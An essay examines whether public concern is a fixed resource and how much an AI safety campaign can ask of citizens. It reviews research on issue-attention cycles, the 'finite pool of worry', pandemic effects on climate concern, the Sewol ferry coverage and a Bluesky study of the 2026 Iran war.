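# Whether public concern is limited, and how much an AI campaign can ask

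## The claim that public concern is limited, and five things it can mean

The limited-concern claim is that each person has a fixed amount of concern for public causes, so more concern for one leaves less for the others. Campaigners appeal to it when deciding how many causes to take up and how much to ask of the public. Researchers have studied versions of it since the 1970s. Political scientists and sociologists ask how issues rise and fall on the public agenda, and psychologists ask whether a new fear weakens an old one. Much of their evidence is about climate change, the economy, war and, since 2020, COVID-19.

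Artificial intelligence is a newer concern than these causes. The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers and campaigners who want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, including human extinction. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) lists some of the movement's demands on governments, such as regulation of the computing power behind AI, export controls, legal liability for very rich companies and treaties between rival states. The people whose support the movement needs already have rent, wars and climate change to think about. If their concern is limited, an AI campaign may do best with one small request, and it may harm other good causes even when it succeeds. But if their concern can grow, a campaign that makes only a small request misses support it could have won.

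### The argument

Written out, the case for asking little has four premises:

1. Each person has a limited amount of some resource for public causes.
2. Different causes draw on the same resource.
3. Persuadable citizens have none of it to spare.
4. So a new cause either displaces an old one or meets with a refusal.

Activists argue that public concern is limited, so a campaign should ask for little. A persuadable citizen is someone who has no settled position on a cause and whose view or behaviour a campaign could change. An ask is whatever the campaign requests of that person: a belief, a vote, a signature, money, time or support for a policy.

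Premises 1 and 2 are weaker than they look. Suppose a person has a capacity *C* and the causes they already follow use up amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. A common limit means only that

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *C*.

A new cause that needs an amount *a* has to displace other causes only if *a* is larger than what remains, *C* − (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ). Someone who follows no causes, for example, has a limit but also has plenty of room for a new one. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, that persuadable people have nothing left over.

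Premise 4 conflates two outcomes that matter to different people. If a citizen drops climate change for AI, the AI campaign gains a supporter and the climate campaign loses one. Researchers call this crowding out, meaning a fall in attention, worry, priority or action for one issue caused by a rise for another. If the citizen turns the AI campaign away, the climate campaign loses nothing and the AI campaign has wasted its effort. Both outcomes are tactical problems for a campaigner, but crowding out is also a moral problem, at least if the displaced cause was a good one.

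The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Scarcity is a reason to choose an ask carefully, but it is a reason to choose a small one only if bigger asks use up more of the scarce resource. Whether they do depends on what the resource is.

### Five candidates for the resource

Attention is the time and thought a person or a medium gives an issue. Researchers measure it by reading, posting, news coverage or people's own reports. Premise 1 is close to a truism for attention, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, distinguished limits on an audience's time, access to the media, and psychological capacity. He took the psychological limit to be the tightest, because people who have to follow several things at once tire and do each of them worse. On that view, a person with a free evening may still have no attention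 to spare. Carrying capacity is the number of issues a person, a medium or an institution can deal with at one time.

Worry is how anxious a person says they are about a threat, rated separately for each threat. The rating scales don't limit the total, so any limit would have to come from human emotion. The hypothesis that such a limit exists is called the finite pool of worry. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that attending more to one threat reduces attention to others, whether or not worry changes.

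Priority is where an issue stands when a person must choose among issues. The standard instrument is the most-important-problem question, in which a pollster asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. From the answers analysts usually infer salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind when people think about politics. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that the question mixes two things. An issue can be important to someone without being a problem (a country at peace still needs defending), and it can be a problem without mattering much. In his formal version, each issue *j* carries a weight *b*ⱼ for how much it counts in a person's political judgments, and one person's weights sum to 1. The size of the problem is the distance between what the person wants, *S*ⱼ, and what they are getting, *Q*ⱼ. In the simplest case, the degree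 to which the issue is an important problem is the product

IPⱼ = *b*ⱼ × |*S*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|,

and the most important problem is whichever issue has the largest product. Only one issue can win, however much the person cares about the rest.

Action covers what people do for a cause, such as giving up evenings, donating money, signing petitions and voting. Evenings and money are scarce in the ordinary sense, but signing a petition takes almost no time, and one vote can serve several causes if a candidate supports them all.

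Trust in the advocate differs from the other four meanings because the limited resource belongs to the campaigner. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* treats this trust as credibility that the whole movement shares and that every off-topic political opinion reduces. A listener who has time and is able to worry about more may still stop listening if they lose trust in the advocate.

### One citizen, with invented numbers

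Every figure in this example is made up. Ruth spends 30 minutes a day on the news: 12 on rising prices, 10 on climate change and 8 on war. She rates her worry about each at 7 out of 10 and names prices as the country's most important problem. She helps a climate group one evening a month. Then she hears about the dangers of AI from a campaigner whose trustworthiness she rates at 8 out of 10.

| Resource | What AI adds | What must fall by arithmetic |
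|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6 minutes of AI news a day | 6 minutes in total from the other three, if she keeps to 30 |
| Worry | A rating of 7 for AI | Nothing |
| Priority | A place in her ranking | Prices lose first place only if AI takes it |
| Action | A request for one evening a month | The climate group's evening, if she says yes and still gives only one |
| Trust | The campaigner also starts posting about housing | Nothing |

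The attention row holds only if she keeps to half an hour of news. Suppose she reads for 36 minutes instead, taking the extra six from television or sleep. She still spends 12 minutes on prices, but their share of her news drops from 40 percent to 33 percent. A study that measures attention in shares will therefore record a loss for the old issues even when nobody reads less about them.

Ruth's worry ratings for three threats add up to 21 before AI is added as a fourth. If she had a fixed pool of 21 points and spread it evenly, she would then rate each threat 5.25. A survey could show that this prediction is false. She might stay at 7 on everything, for a total of 28, or even go up to 8 if one fear makes the world in general seem more dangerous.

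Priority is different again, because an issue's rank also depends on the other issues. Suppose Ruth gives prices a weight of 0.5, climate change 0.3 and war 0.2, and the gaps between what she wants and what she gets are 4, 6 and 5. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, so prices come first. If inflation eases until the gap on prices is 3, their product falls to 1.5 and climate change becomes her most important problem, although neither the climate nor her view of it has changed. Wlezien made the same point about the polls: "Give us peace and we need to look elsewhere" for a most important problem. An issue can also slide down the list because another got worse. If AI enters with a weight of 0.2, the three older weights have to shrink until they total 0.8, but only because the weights are defined to sum to 1, as they would be even for a person with boundless concern.

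Ruth can refuse to give the evening, swap it, or give a second one. Another limit has nothing to do with rival causes. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the term single action bias for the tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reports that American farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to have irrigation (a correlation of −0.52) or crop insurance (−0.47). Weber's explanation is that the first step relieves the worry that prompted it. The correlations would look the same if storage made insurance less necessary, so they are suggestive at best. But if she is right,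 and the same applies in politics, a petition could use up the impulse that might have brought Ruth to a meeting. Campaigners would then have a reason to make their one request substantial.

Arithmetic can't predict how the campaigner's posts about housing will affect Ruth's trust, because the effect depends on her view of them. If she dislikes them, her trust may fall from 8 to 5, and she may find the AI message less convincing too. If she agrees with them, her trust may rise to 9.

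### Where the idea came from

The writers whom people cite for the limited-concern claim had different resources in mind. The economist Anthony Downs wrote about attention. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a cycle that many American domestic problems go through. At first, only experts or interest groups are alarmed by a bad condition. Then the public discovers it and becomes alarmed, but has great confidence that somebody can fix it. People slowly learn what fixing it would require, including what they would have to give up. Interest then declines and revives only occasionally.

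Downs attributed most of the decline in attention to the issue itself rather than to competition from newer issues. People grow discouraged, or feel threatened and suppress the thought, or get bored. Around then, a newer issue usually appears and attracts them more strongly. But the older issue is already losing attention, so a campaign could lose its audience this way even without a competitor. Downs also thought that problems which have been through the cycle keep more attention, on average, than problems the public has never discovered, partly because the agencies and programmes set up at the peak continue to exist.

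Peters and Hogwood pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that Downs worked from his own impression of the environmental issue. They looked for the cycle in a record of 2,071 changes to United States federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. This is evidence about government and reveals little about what citizens think, but it fits Downs's view that a faded issue does not return to where it began.

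The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, introduced the language of scarcity. They treated public attention as a resource for which problems compete, in the media and in other public arenas with finite carrying capacities. In their model, the limit is primarily on the arenas. A front page has room for only so many stories, however many its readers could take in. They also wrote, in a passage Zhu quotes, that once people have dealt with the problems that affect them directly, they may have little "surplus compassion" left for other problems. It is an open question how far this second limit applies to an AI campaign, since a parent who expects AI to take their child's job is not drawing on surplus compassion.

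Zhu turned the competition into an explicit zero-sum theory, in which any new issue joins the public agenda "at the cost of other issue(s)". He based the theory on the limits of the audience. His most direct evidence was that survey respondents who may name as many important issues as they like name four or five at most, on average. But this measures how many issues people can name in an interview, and someone who names four may well care about a fifth when a canvasser brings it up.

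The idea that worry is limited came from psychology, though accounts of its origin differ slightly. The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining "finite pool of worry" in 1991. Weber cites them for the observation that concern about one risk falls as worry about another rises, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Her own evidence came from an exercise in which Argentine farmers who received a bad seasonal forecast became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics. She also suggested, without giving figures, that fear of terrorism after September 11, 2001 had lowered Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties. She therefore warned that people who raise the alarm about climate change should consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind.

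The warning spread more widely than the evidence justified. Seventeen years later, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-authored, stated that there was no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis. It found that during the pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) had found much the same split in Britain between what people tweeted about and how serious they thought climate change was.

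### What would count for or against each premise

To test whether the resource is limited, researchers have to measure its total before and after a new threat appears. Premise 1 gains support if people's worry ratings still add up to the same amount, or if a town's charities still raise the same sum between them, and it loses support if the total grows. Rankings and percentage shares cannot test this because their totals are fixed.

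It is harder to establish whether causes share a pool (premise 2). The best evidence would be that people became less concerned about an old issue after something raised their concern about a new one, although the old issue itself had not changed. Even then, the fall would have more than one explanation. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) sets out four rival accounts of what a new crisis does to older concerns. On the finite-pool account, people run short of emotional and mental resources. On the rational prioritisation account, they weigh the dangers and deliberately rank the less urgent one lower for now. The other two accounts predict a rise in concern, either because worry spreads from one subject to another or because living through one risk makes people more alert to risks in general. Researchers cannot use a priority question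 to distinguish exhaustion from deliberate ranking, since both move the old issue down. Separate worry ratings work better, though a person may still lower an old threat from 7 to 6 merely because it looks smaller beside the new one. Trust is simpler to test. Researchers can show people the same AI message from the same advocate, vary what else the advocate has said, and see whether belief in the message changes.

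Premise 3 is about persuadable citizens, so national averages can mislead in either direction. Committed activists may be busy while undecided people have time to spare, or undecided people may be undecided because work and family leave them no time. Evidence that people without settled views on AI could take up the issue only by dropping something else would support the premise, while evidence that they took it up without dropping anything would count against it.

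To test premise 4, researchers would need to make the request to a random half of a group and follow everyone afterwards. If the request crowded out other causes, the half that heard it would do less for those causes than the other half. Refusals need more careful interpretation, because someone who refuses could still have plenty of concern left. They may not believe the warning, may think the petition is pointless, or may dislike the person asking.

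## Attention: how many issues the public can follow at once

Of the five resources, attention has the most obvious limit, because a day has only so many hours. News organisations have limits too. An editor who adds a report on AI to a half-hour bulletin has to drop or shorten another one. Sky News launched a daily climate show in April 2021, ahead of the UN climate summit in Glasgow. A year later, it moved the show from 8.30 in the evening to 3.30 in the afternoon (Hulme, *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*).

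In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, public problems compete for attention in arenas such as newspapers and television channels. Each arena has its own carrying capacity, so one problem gains only if others lose. This is a stronger claim than that people's time is limited, since a reader could make time for AI by skipping the football. In the model, a problem does better if it is dramatic and new, fits the culture and politics of the moment, and suits the way the newspaper or channel works. Severity matters less than these, so a problem can become prominent without getting worse, or disappear from view without getting better. A story that does well in one arena also tends to spread to the others.

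Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of this account into equations. Let *v*ᵢ be the share of an arena's attention that topic *i* has now and *u*ᵢ the share it had one period ago. Its potential share in the next period is

*p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + α(*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) + noise.

The parameter α measures how strongly users and ranking algorithms favour whatever is already rising, and the noise term covers all outside influences. The model then sets any negative result to zero and divides every share by the total so that they sum to 1. Suppose AI had 10 percent of a forum's attention last week and has 20 percent this week. If α is 0.5, AI will have 25 percent next week, before noise, and everything else combined will fall from 80 percent to 75. Growth eventually stops because no topic can have more than 100 percent of the attention.

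This model assumes a fixed total, so it can't be evidence that the total is fixed. Castaldo and colleagues defend the assumption for online media by arguing that although space there is almost unlimited, readers' time and compassion are still scarce. That is plausible but needs testing on real readers.

### Downs's cycle and two surges of attention to AI

In the equations, attention rises and falls without anyone learning anything. Downs thought that people lose interest largely because of what they learn. Peters and Hogwood list his five stages:

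1. Obscurity, before the public notices the problem.
2. Alarmed discovery, with high hopes of a solution.
3. Growing awareness of what a solution would cost.
4. Fading interest.
5. An aftermath, which Downs called, in a phrase that the political scientist Cahn quotes, "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

The first stage is easy to identify for AI, because the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction circulated for years among researchers and in online forums before politicians took it up. The second stage has two plausible dates.

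On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked experts to sign an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) places the letter among a series of alarming news stories that followed the release of ChatGPT. Coverage had begun to grow before the letter. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which sorted Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed, found a marked increase from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition in policing, increased most, while those about long-term risks increased modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

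The tone of the news changed as well. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of coverage before and after ChatGPT's release and found a much larger share of warnings afterward. Writers also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what the risk was or who faced it. All this fits alarmed discovery, though neither study isolates the effect of the letter. The Swedish figures also can't show a later decline, because they are a running total, which can level off but never fall.

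The other date is September 2026. On the evening of the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. By the next day the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour. Forlini (2026) put the figure above 150 million on 10 September, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put it at 169 million on the 13th. So the post got over 150 million views in about two days and at most 19 million in the next three. A view can be a glance while scrolling, and views of every post slow down, so we can't tell from these numbers how long people went on thinking about AI.

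The reaction was much larger than earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million views in two days.

This sequence doesn't fit Downs's cycle well. If the public discovered the problem in 2023, then 2026 should have been one of the lesser recurrences. But most people may not have discovered the problem in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people learning only in September 2026 that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. If so, the decline is still to come. The cycle can fit both histories because Downs didn't say how long its stages last. He was also unclear about which problems go through it,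 as Peters and Hogwood complained. He wrote of "most key domestic problems" in one place and "not all major social problems" in another.

Parts of Downs's second and third stages also fit AI badly. The second stage combines alarm with confidence in a solution, but Forlini complained that Coxon's post left readers anxious and didn't say what they were supposed to do. In the third stage, people learn what they would have to sacrifice for a solution. By September 2026, many Americans already had a view about the drawbacks of AI itself. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Slowing AI may look like a benefit to someone who already opposes a nearby data center. If so, learning what the policy involves could keep that person interested for longer than Downs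 would predict.

Lichtenberg thinks this opposition helps explain the size of the surge. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. An early post may pass a threshold of visibility through luck or timing, and then people share it because others have. This is close to what α represents in Castaldo and colleagues' equations. An endorsement from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also strengthened the story. A single episode isn't enough to show how much each of these causes contributed.

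Even a short surge of attention can matter to a campaign. Peters and Hogwood found that American governments reorganised agencies most actively during a peak of public concern or just after it. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Researchers can't tell from one post's view count whether AI took this attention from other causes. They have to measure at least two topics together.

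### Climate change during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test whether a new threat draws attention away from older ones, because it was huge and had little to do with most of them. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021 and found that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The relationship held from day to day and from year to year. The decline is more striking because Twitter had more users in 2020 and 2021 than before, and there was more wildfire damage in the United States and more Atlantic hurricanes to tweet about.

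Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell back. So even during the pandemic, a sufficiently dramatic event could get people to share climate news, at least for a while.

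The tweets that remained were also less fearful and angry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that this link between COVID-19 and the emotions in climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. Sisco and colleagues' surveys suggest that calmer tweets may not mean people were less worried, since attention to climate change fell while worry did not.

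The fall in volume may have causes other than limited attention. The pandemic kept climate protesters off the streets and delayed the Glasgow summit by a year, so there was less climate news to share. The totals also don't show whether the people who used to tweet about the climate switched to the virus, or went quiet while other people tweeted about it.

### Two culprits for one disaster

Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, looked for displacement within a single story rather than between separate ones like the climate and the virus. On 16 April 2014 the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea and more than 300 people died, most of them teenagers on a school trip. Many Koreans blamed President Park Geun-hye's government for a botched rescue. Then the police began a nationwide hunt for the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, and critics suspected the government of using him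 as a scapegoat.

Jang and Park counted how often news articles, tweets and blog posts about the Sewol mentioned the government and how often they mentioned Yu on each of 122 days. After allowing for weekdays and long-term trends, they found that the government got less attention on days when Yu got more. In online news, when coverage of Yu was one standard deviation higher, coverage of the government was about 0.29 standard deviations lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.29). The coefficient was −0.36 for Twitter and −0.25 for blogs. It was negative at both conservative newspapers (−0.28 and −0.37) and both liberal ones (−0.42 and −0.38), although the liberal papers had good reason to keep up the pressure on President Park.

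Jang and Park suggest that Twitter and blogs, which have no page limits, showed the same pattern because their users' minds have limits. Their own data give reason to doubt this. Only 20 percent of the tweets about the disaster mentioned the government and only 3 percent mentioned Yu, so tweets about him could have displaced plenty of other material. A single tweet could also mention both. News coverage of Yu on earlier days helped predict how much people tweeted about him, but tweets did not predict the news, so Twitter users may just have followed the news from one episode of the story to the next. The result is good evidence that two parts of one issue can displace each other, but weaker evidence that a mental limit was responsible.

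### Bluesky and the Iran war

*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) followed individuals, unlike the pandemic and Sewol studies. It covers Bluesky, a social network that gives users more control over their feeds than most rivals do, before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The data include 91.0 million English-language posts and 645.5 million reposts, which users make when they pass someone else's post on to their own followers. The data span four windows of about three months each: two before the war (from September 2025), one covering its first three months, and one from 29 May to 26 August 2026.

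A language model sorted each post into one of five categories: the Iran war, Israel-Palestine, Russia-Ukraine, other politics, or not political. Kalashi and colleagues estimated that the model was right about 97 percent of the time, based on a human coder's check of 239 posts.

They then gave each user a profile for each window, based only on reposts about the three conflicts. They classed users with fewer than three such reposts in a window as insufficiently active. A profile was dominated by one conflict if at least 60 percent of the user's reposts were about it. The other profiles were for users who split their reposts between two conflicts, with at least 25 percent on each, or among all three, with at least 20 percent on each.

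After war broke out, the group of users who focused mainly on Iran grew more than tenfold. Nearly half of those who had focused mainly on Russia-Ukraine moved directly into it. Users focused on Israel-Palestine were less likely to switch and more often kept their old focus or combined it with Iran. The group that followed all three conflicts shrank. Some active users dropped out, while many others became active who had hardly reposted anything about the conflicts before, so their new activity can't have taken much attention away from the older wars.

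The shift of the Ukraine group may not be crowding out, because a user's profile can change without the user reposting any less about Ukraine. For example, a user who reposts 8 posts about Ukraine and 2 about Gaza before the Iran war has a profile that is 80 percent Ukraine. If they repost just as many about each during the war, plus 20 about Iran, Iran dominates their profile at 67 percent.

Kalashi and colleagues therefore compared changes in the number of reposts with changes in their share of everything a user reposted. They divided users into 15 groups by how active and how political they had been before the war. In every group, people who increased their reposts about Iran also tended to increase their reposts about everything else, with correlations ranging from about 0.10 to 0.87. These correlations don't rule out the possibility that the war drew attention away from other topics.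 Someone who spends more time on Bluesky will repost more of everything, and might have reposted even more about other topics if there had been no war.

A regression on 986,288 users partly addresses that problem by considering changes in all the other categories at once. Each extra repost about Israel-Palestine was associated with 2.17 extra reposts about Iran, and each extra repost about Russia-Ukraine with 0.20. Other politics competed only weakly with Iran. The coefficient was −0.05, so a user who added 100 reposts on other political subjects would be expected to have about five fewer on Iran.

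The table shows what the new war displaced in users' reposts. It gives the average change in share, in percentage points of a user's reposts, from the three months before the war to its first three months. A user counts as following a conflict if they made at least three reposts about it in the two earlier windows.

| Topic | All users | Followed Russia-Ukraine | Followed Israel-Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
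| Iran war | +2.18 | +6.32 | +4.87 |
| Israel-Palestine | +0.30 | +0.77 | +0.53 |
| Russia-Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Other politics | −3.90 | −7.95 | −7.14 |
| Not political | +1.50 | +1.75 | +1.87 |

Even among people who followed the war in Ukraine, the war's share of posts fell by less than one point on average. Nearly all of the decline was in other politics, which lost more than Iran gained because non-political posts also gained. The Iran war therefore can't account for the whole decline.

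The changes that followed in the summer are also hard to explain as a simple exchange between Iran and other political topics. Iran's share fell by 1.73 points among all users. If the war had only displaced other politics, the share for other politics should have recovered. Instead it fell by another 0.51 points, and non-political posts gained 2.43. Some users may have been tired of politics altogether.

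People's habits only partly returned to what they had been. The groups dominated by Ukraine and by Israel-Palestine grew again, but Iran remained much more prominent than before the war. Kalashi and colleagues also measured how much each user's mix of five topics changed. The mix changed more when the war began than between the two earlier windows for 86 percent of users who followed Ukraine and 78 percent of those who followed Israel-Palestine, but for only 43 percent of users overall. These two groups were also the most likely to move back towards their old mix, with 73 and 66 percent doing so, compared with 37 percent of all users. The new war therefore disrupted the habits of people who already followed wars much more than those of other users. This is weak evidence against the premise that undecided people have no attention to spare, though Bluesky users who ignore wars may have firm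 opinions about them.

The war also connected audiences. Before it, 94 percent of the repost links from users focused on Israel-Palestine went to others with the same focus. During the war's first three months, only 63 percent did, and 26 percent went to users focused on both Israel-Palestine and Iran. By the summer, the share within the group had risen back to 88 percent.

Reposts are a narrow measure of attention. Someone can read every report from Kyiv and repost none of them, or repost a headline without opening the article. Reposts don't measure worry either, since people also share what angers or amuses them. Kalashi and colleagues can't establish what the war caused, because they had no comparison group unaffected by it. They would also miss a user who ignored Ukraine for two weeks and then caught up, because their windows were three months long.

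### Which topics rise together

On Bluesky, attention to Iran and Israel-Palestine rose together, while attention to other politics fell. Ukraine was in between. Kalashi and colleagues suggest that Iran didn't displace Israel-Palestine because the two issues are related, with Israel a party to both conflicts, but they caution that one close comparison and one distant one can't establish this. They also cite a similar finding by Sisco and colleagues, that attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment, which the pandemic was causing.

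The Sewol case complicates the pattern, because the government and the ferry's owner were closely related topics but still competed for attention. One difference is that they were rival answers to the question of who was to blame, whereas news about the war with Iran often gave people a reason to talk about Gaza as well. If this is right, two topics rise together when news about one leads to the other, and displace each other when people treat them as alternatives. None of the studies tested that directly, but it would still be a better guide for an AI campaign than a fixed number of issues, which none of them found. A story about AI and electricity bills might bring in people who already follow the cost of living, while a story about AI in general might only replace some of the other political content in their feeds.

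## Worry: whether a new fear reduces an old one

During the pandemic, people tweeted less about climate change and shared less news about it, but they may not have been less afraid of it. Someone who is still worried may return to the subject once a newer crisis gets less coverage. But if a new fear reduces the old ones, an AI campaign that frightens people could do lasting harm to other causes.

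### The hypothesis and its first evidence

Linville and Fischer's 1991 renewable resources model holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for dealing with events that affect them strongly. On this model, someone who has just coped with one piece of bad news needs time to recover before the next. When Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two such events close together or further apart, people generally preferred to spread them out. The research was not about public causes, and the model does not imply that a person who worries about AI must worry less about climate change. A capacity that renews itself could limit how many shocks someone can take in a week and still let their standing worries grow in number for years.

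Weber (2006) turned the idea into a hypothesis about public risks. She argued that worry moves people to protect themselves, and that global warming arouses little of it because its consequences seem abstract and distant. An obvious remedy is to describe the consequences more vividly, but she warned that this could reduce worry about other risks. If worry is limited, worry about climate change will also fall whenever a war or a recession begins, since those dangers feel closer.

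Her main evidence was Hansen and colleagues' experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, the second of which included a forecast of bad weather. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics (including its effect on taxes), the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. With the bad forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk was the same. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

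A strength of the experiment is that it changed only one threat, but all four worries concerned the income from a single harvest. A farmer who expects a poor crop also expects to have less for the government to tax, so he may have good reason to worry less about politics that season. A citizen's worries about AI and the climate are not linked in this way.

The hypothesis became popular as an explanation of what happened after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. Fewer Americans reported concern about climate change after the crisis (Reynolds, 2021, *Despite anxiety about Covid-19, climate change remains a key concern*). *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) summarises two studies that connected economic trouble with lower concern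 about the climate. Lorraine Whitmarsh found that people thought climate change much less severe in 2008 than in 2003, and attributed the change to the looming crisis. Scruggs and Benegal found that short-term economic concerns, especially about unemployment, strongly reduced concern about the climate.

Whitmarsh's comparison is weak evidence about the effects of the crisis, because most of the years between 2003 and 2008 came before it. Comparisons between places are better evidence, because a change in national politics or news coverage affects every town and so is less likely to explain differences between them. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) cites earlier research in which people were less concerned about global warming where local unemployment was higher.

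Even so, the fall may reflect doubt rather than a loss of worry. Whitmarsh described people expressing "doubt about the reality or severity of the issue", and someone who has no worry to spare doesn't need to decide that the danger is unreal. The doubt fits at least as well with the explanation that, when money is short, cutting emissions looks expensive and people look for reasons to think it unnecessary.

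After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people became more anxious about nuclear accidents but less anxious about global warming and even about chemical additives in food, as Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) recount in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*. This is harder to explain by cost, because people don't have to choose between safe reactors and safe food. But food additives may simply seem minor to someone who has just watched a reactor explode on television.

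### Fear that spreads

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), published eight years before Linville and Fischer's paper, gives evidence pointing the opposite way. Johnson and Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report and then estimate how frequent various dangers were. People who had read about a tragic death gave higher estimates for many causes of death. The researchers had expected the largest increases for dangers similar to the one in the report, but similarity made no difference. A cheerful story lowered the estimates just as widely. They concluded that the stories changed people's mood, which then affected every judgment of risk.

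Researchers now call this affect generalisation. Marasco and colleagues describe a narrower version, in which worry spreads by association to related threats. If the 1983 result carries over, a frightening story about AI could make people more worried about floods and burglary too. If the narrower version is right, the story might help only causes that people connect with AI, such as privacy or jobs.

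The experiments measured estimates of frequency, not worry. A person can raise their estimate of deaths from fire without becoming more afraid of fire. The experiments also tested people minutes after they read a story, so the results can't show the effect of a year of alarming news, which the pandemic provided.

### Britain in lockdown

Evensen and colleagues questioned the same British people before and during the pandemic. In April 2019, 2,777 people completed an online survey, with quotas to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, education and past votes. In the second half of June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered again. Because the same people answered both times, a change in their answers couldn't come from the second sample including more environmentalists.

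Four questions covered how serious climate change was, and answers to three of them did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, on how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. That is a Cohen's *d* (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.09, and Evensen and colleagues treat anything below 0.10 as less than a small effect. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. For example, agreement that people exaggerate the human role fell by 0.13 points.

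Respondents also had to say whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent climate change. For the world as a whole, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent climate change. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year ending February 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months.

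The main weakness is that judging a problem serious isn't quite the same as worrying about it. Many people would call a famine abroad extremely serious without worrying about it much. The question about the respondent's own family probably comes closest to measuring worry, and it was the only one of the four to show a fall. Evensen and colleagues recommended that future studies use more emotional measures.

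Other events in the 14 months between the surveys could also have kept concern from falling, including large climate protests, the Australian wildfires and the British government's legal commitment to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard about the protests, fires, floods and melting glaciers had changed their view of climate change more than others. They hadn't, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling it out. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19*, which used a long-running household survey in Germany, similarly found that the pandemic made Germans more concerned about the economy and health but didn't lower their concern about the climate.

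### Six cities, with attention and worry measured separately

If only attention is limited, a new threat should make people think and talk less about old ones without making them less worried. If worry is limited too, people should also worry less about the old threats. Sisco and colleagues measured both attention and worry, so they could compare these predictions. They collected about 15,000 survey responses in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York from December 2019 to August 2020. An early presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, also lists 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and a representative survey of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020.

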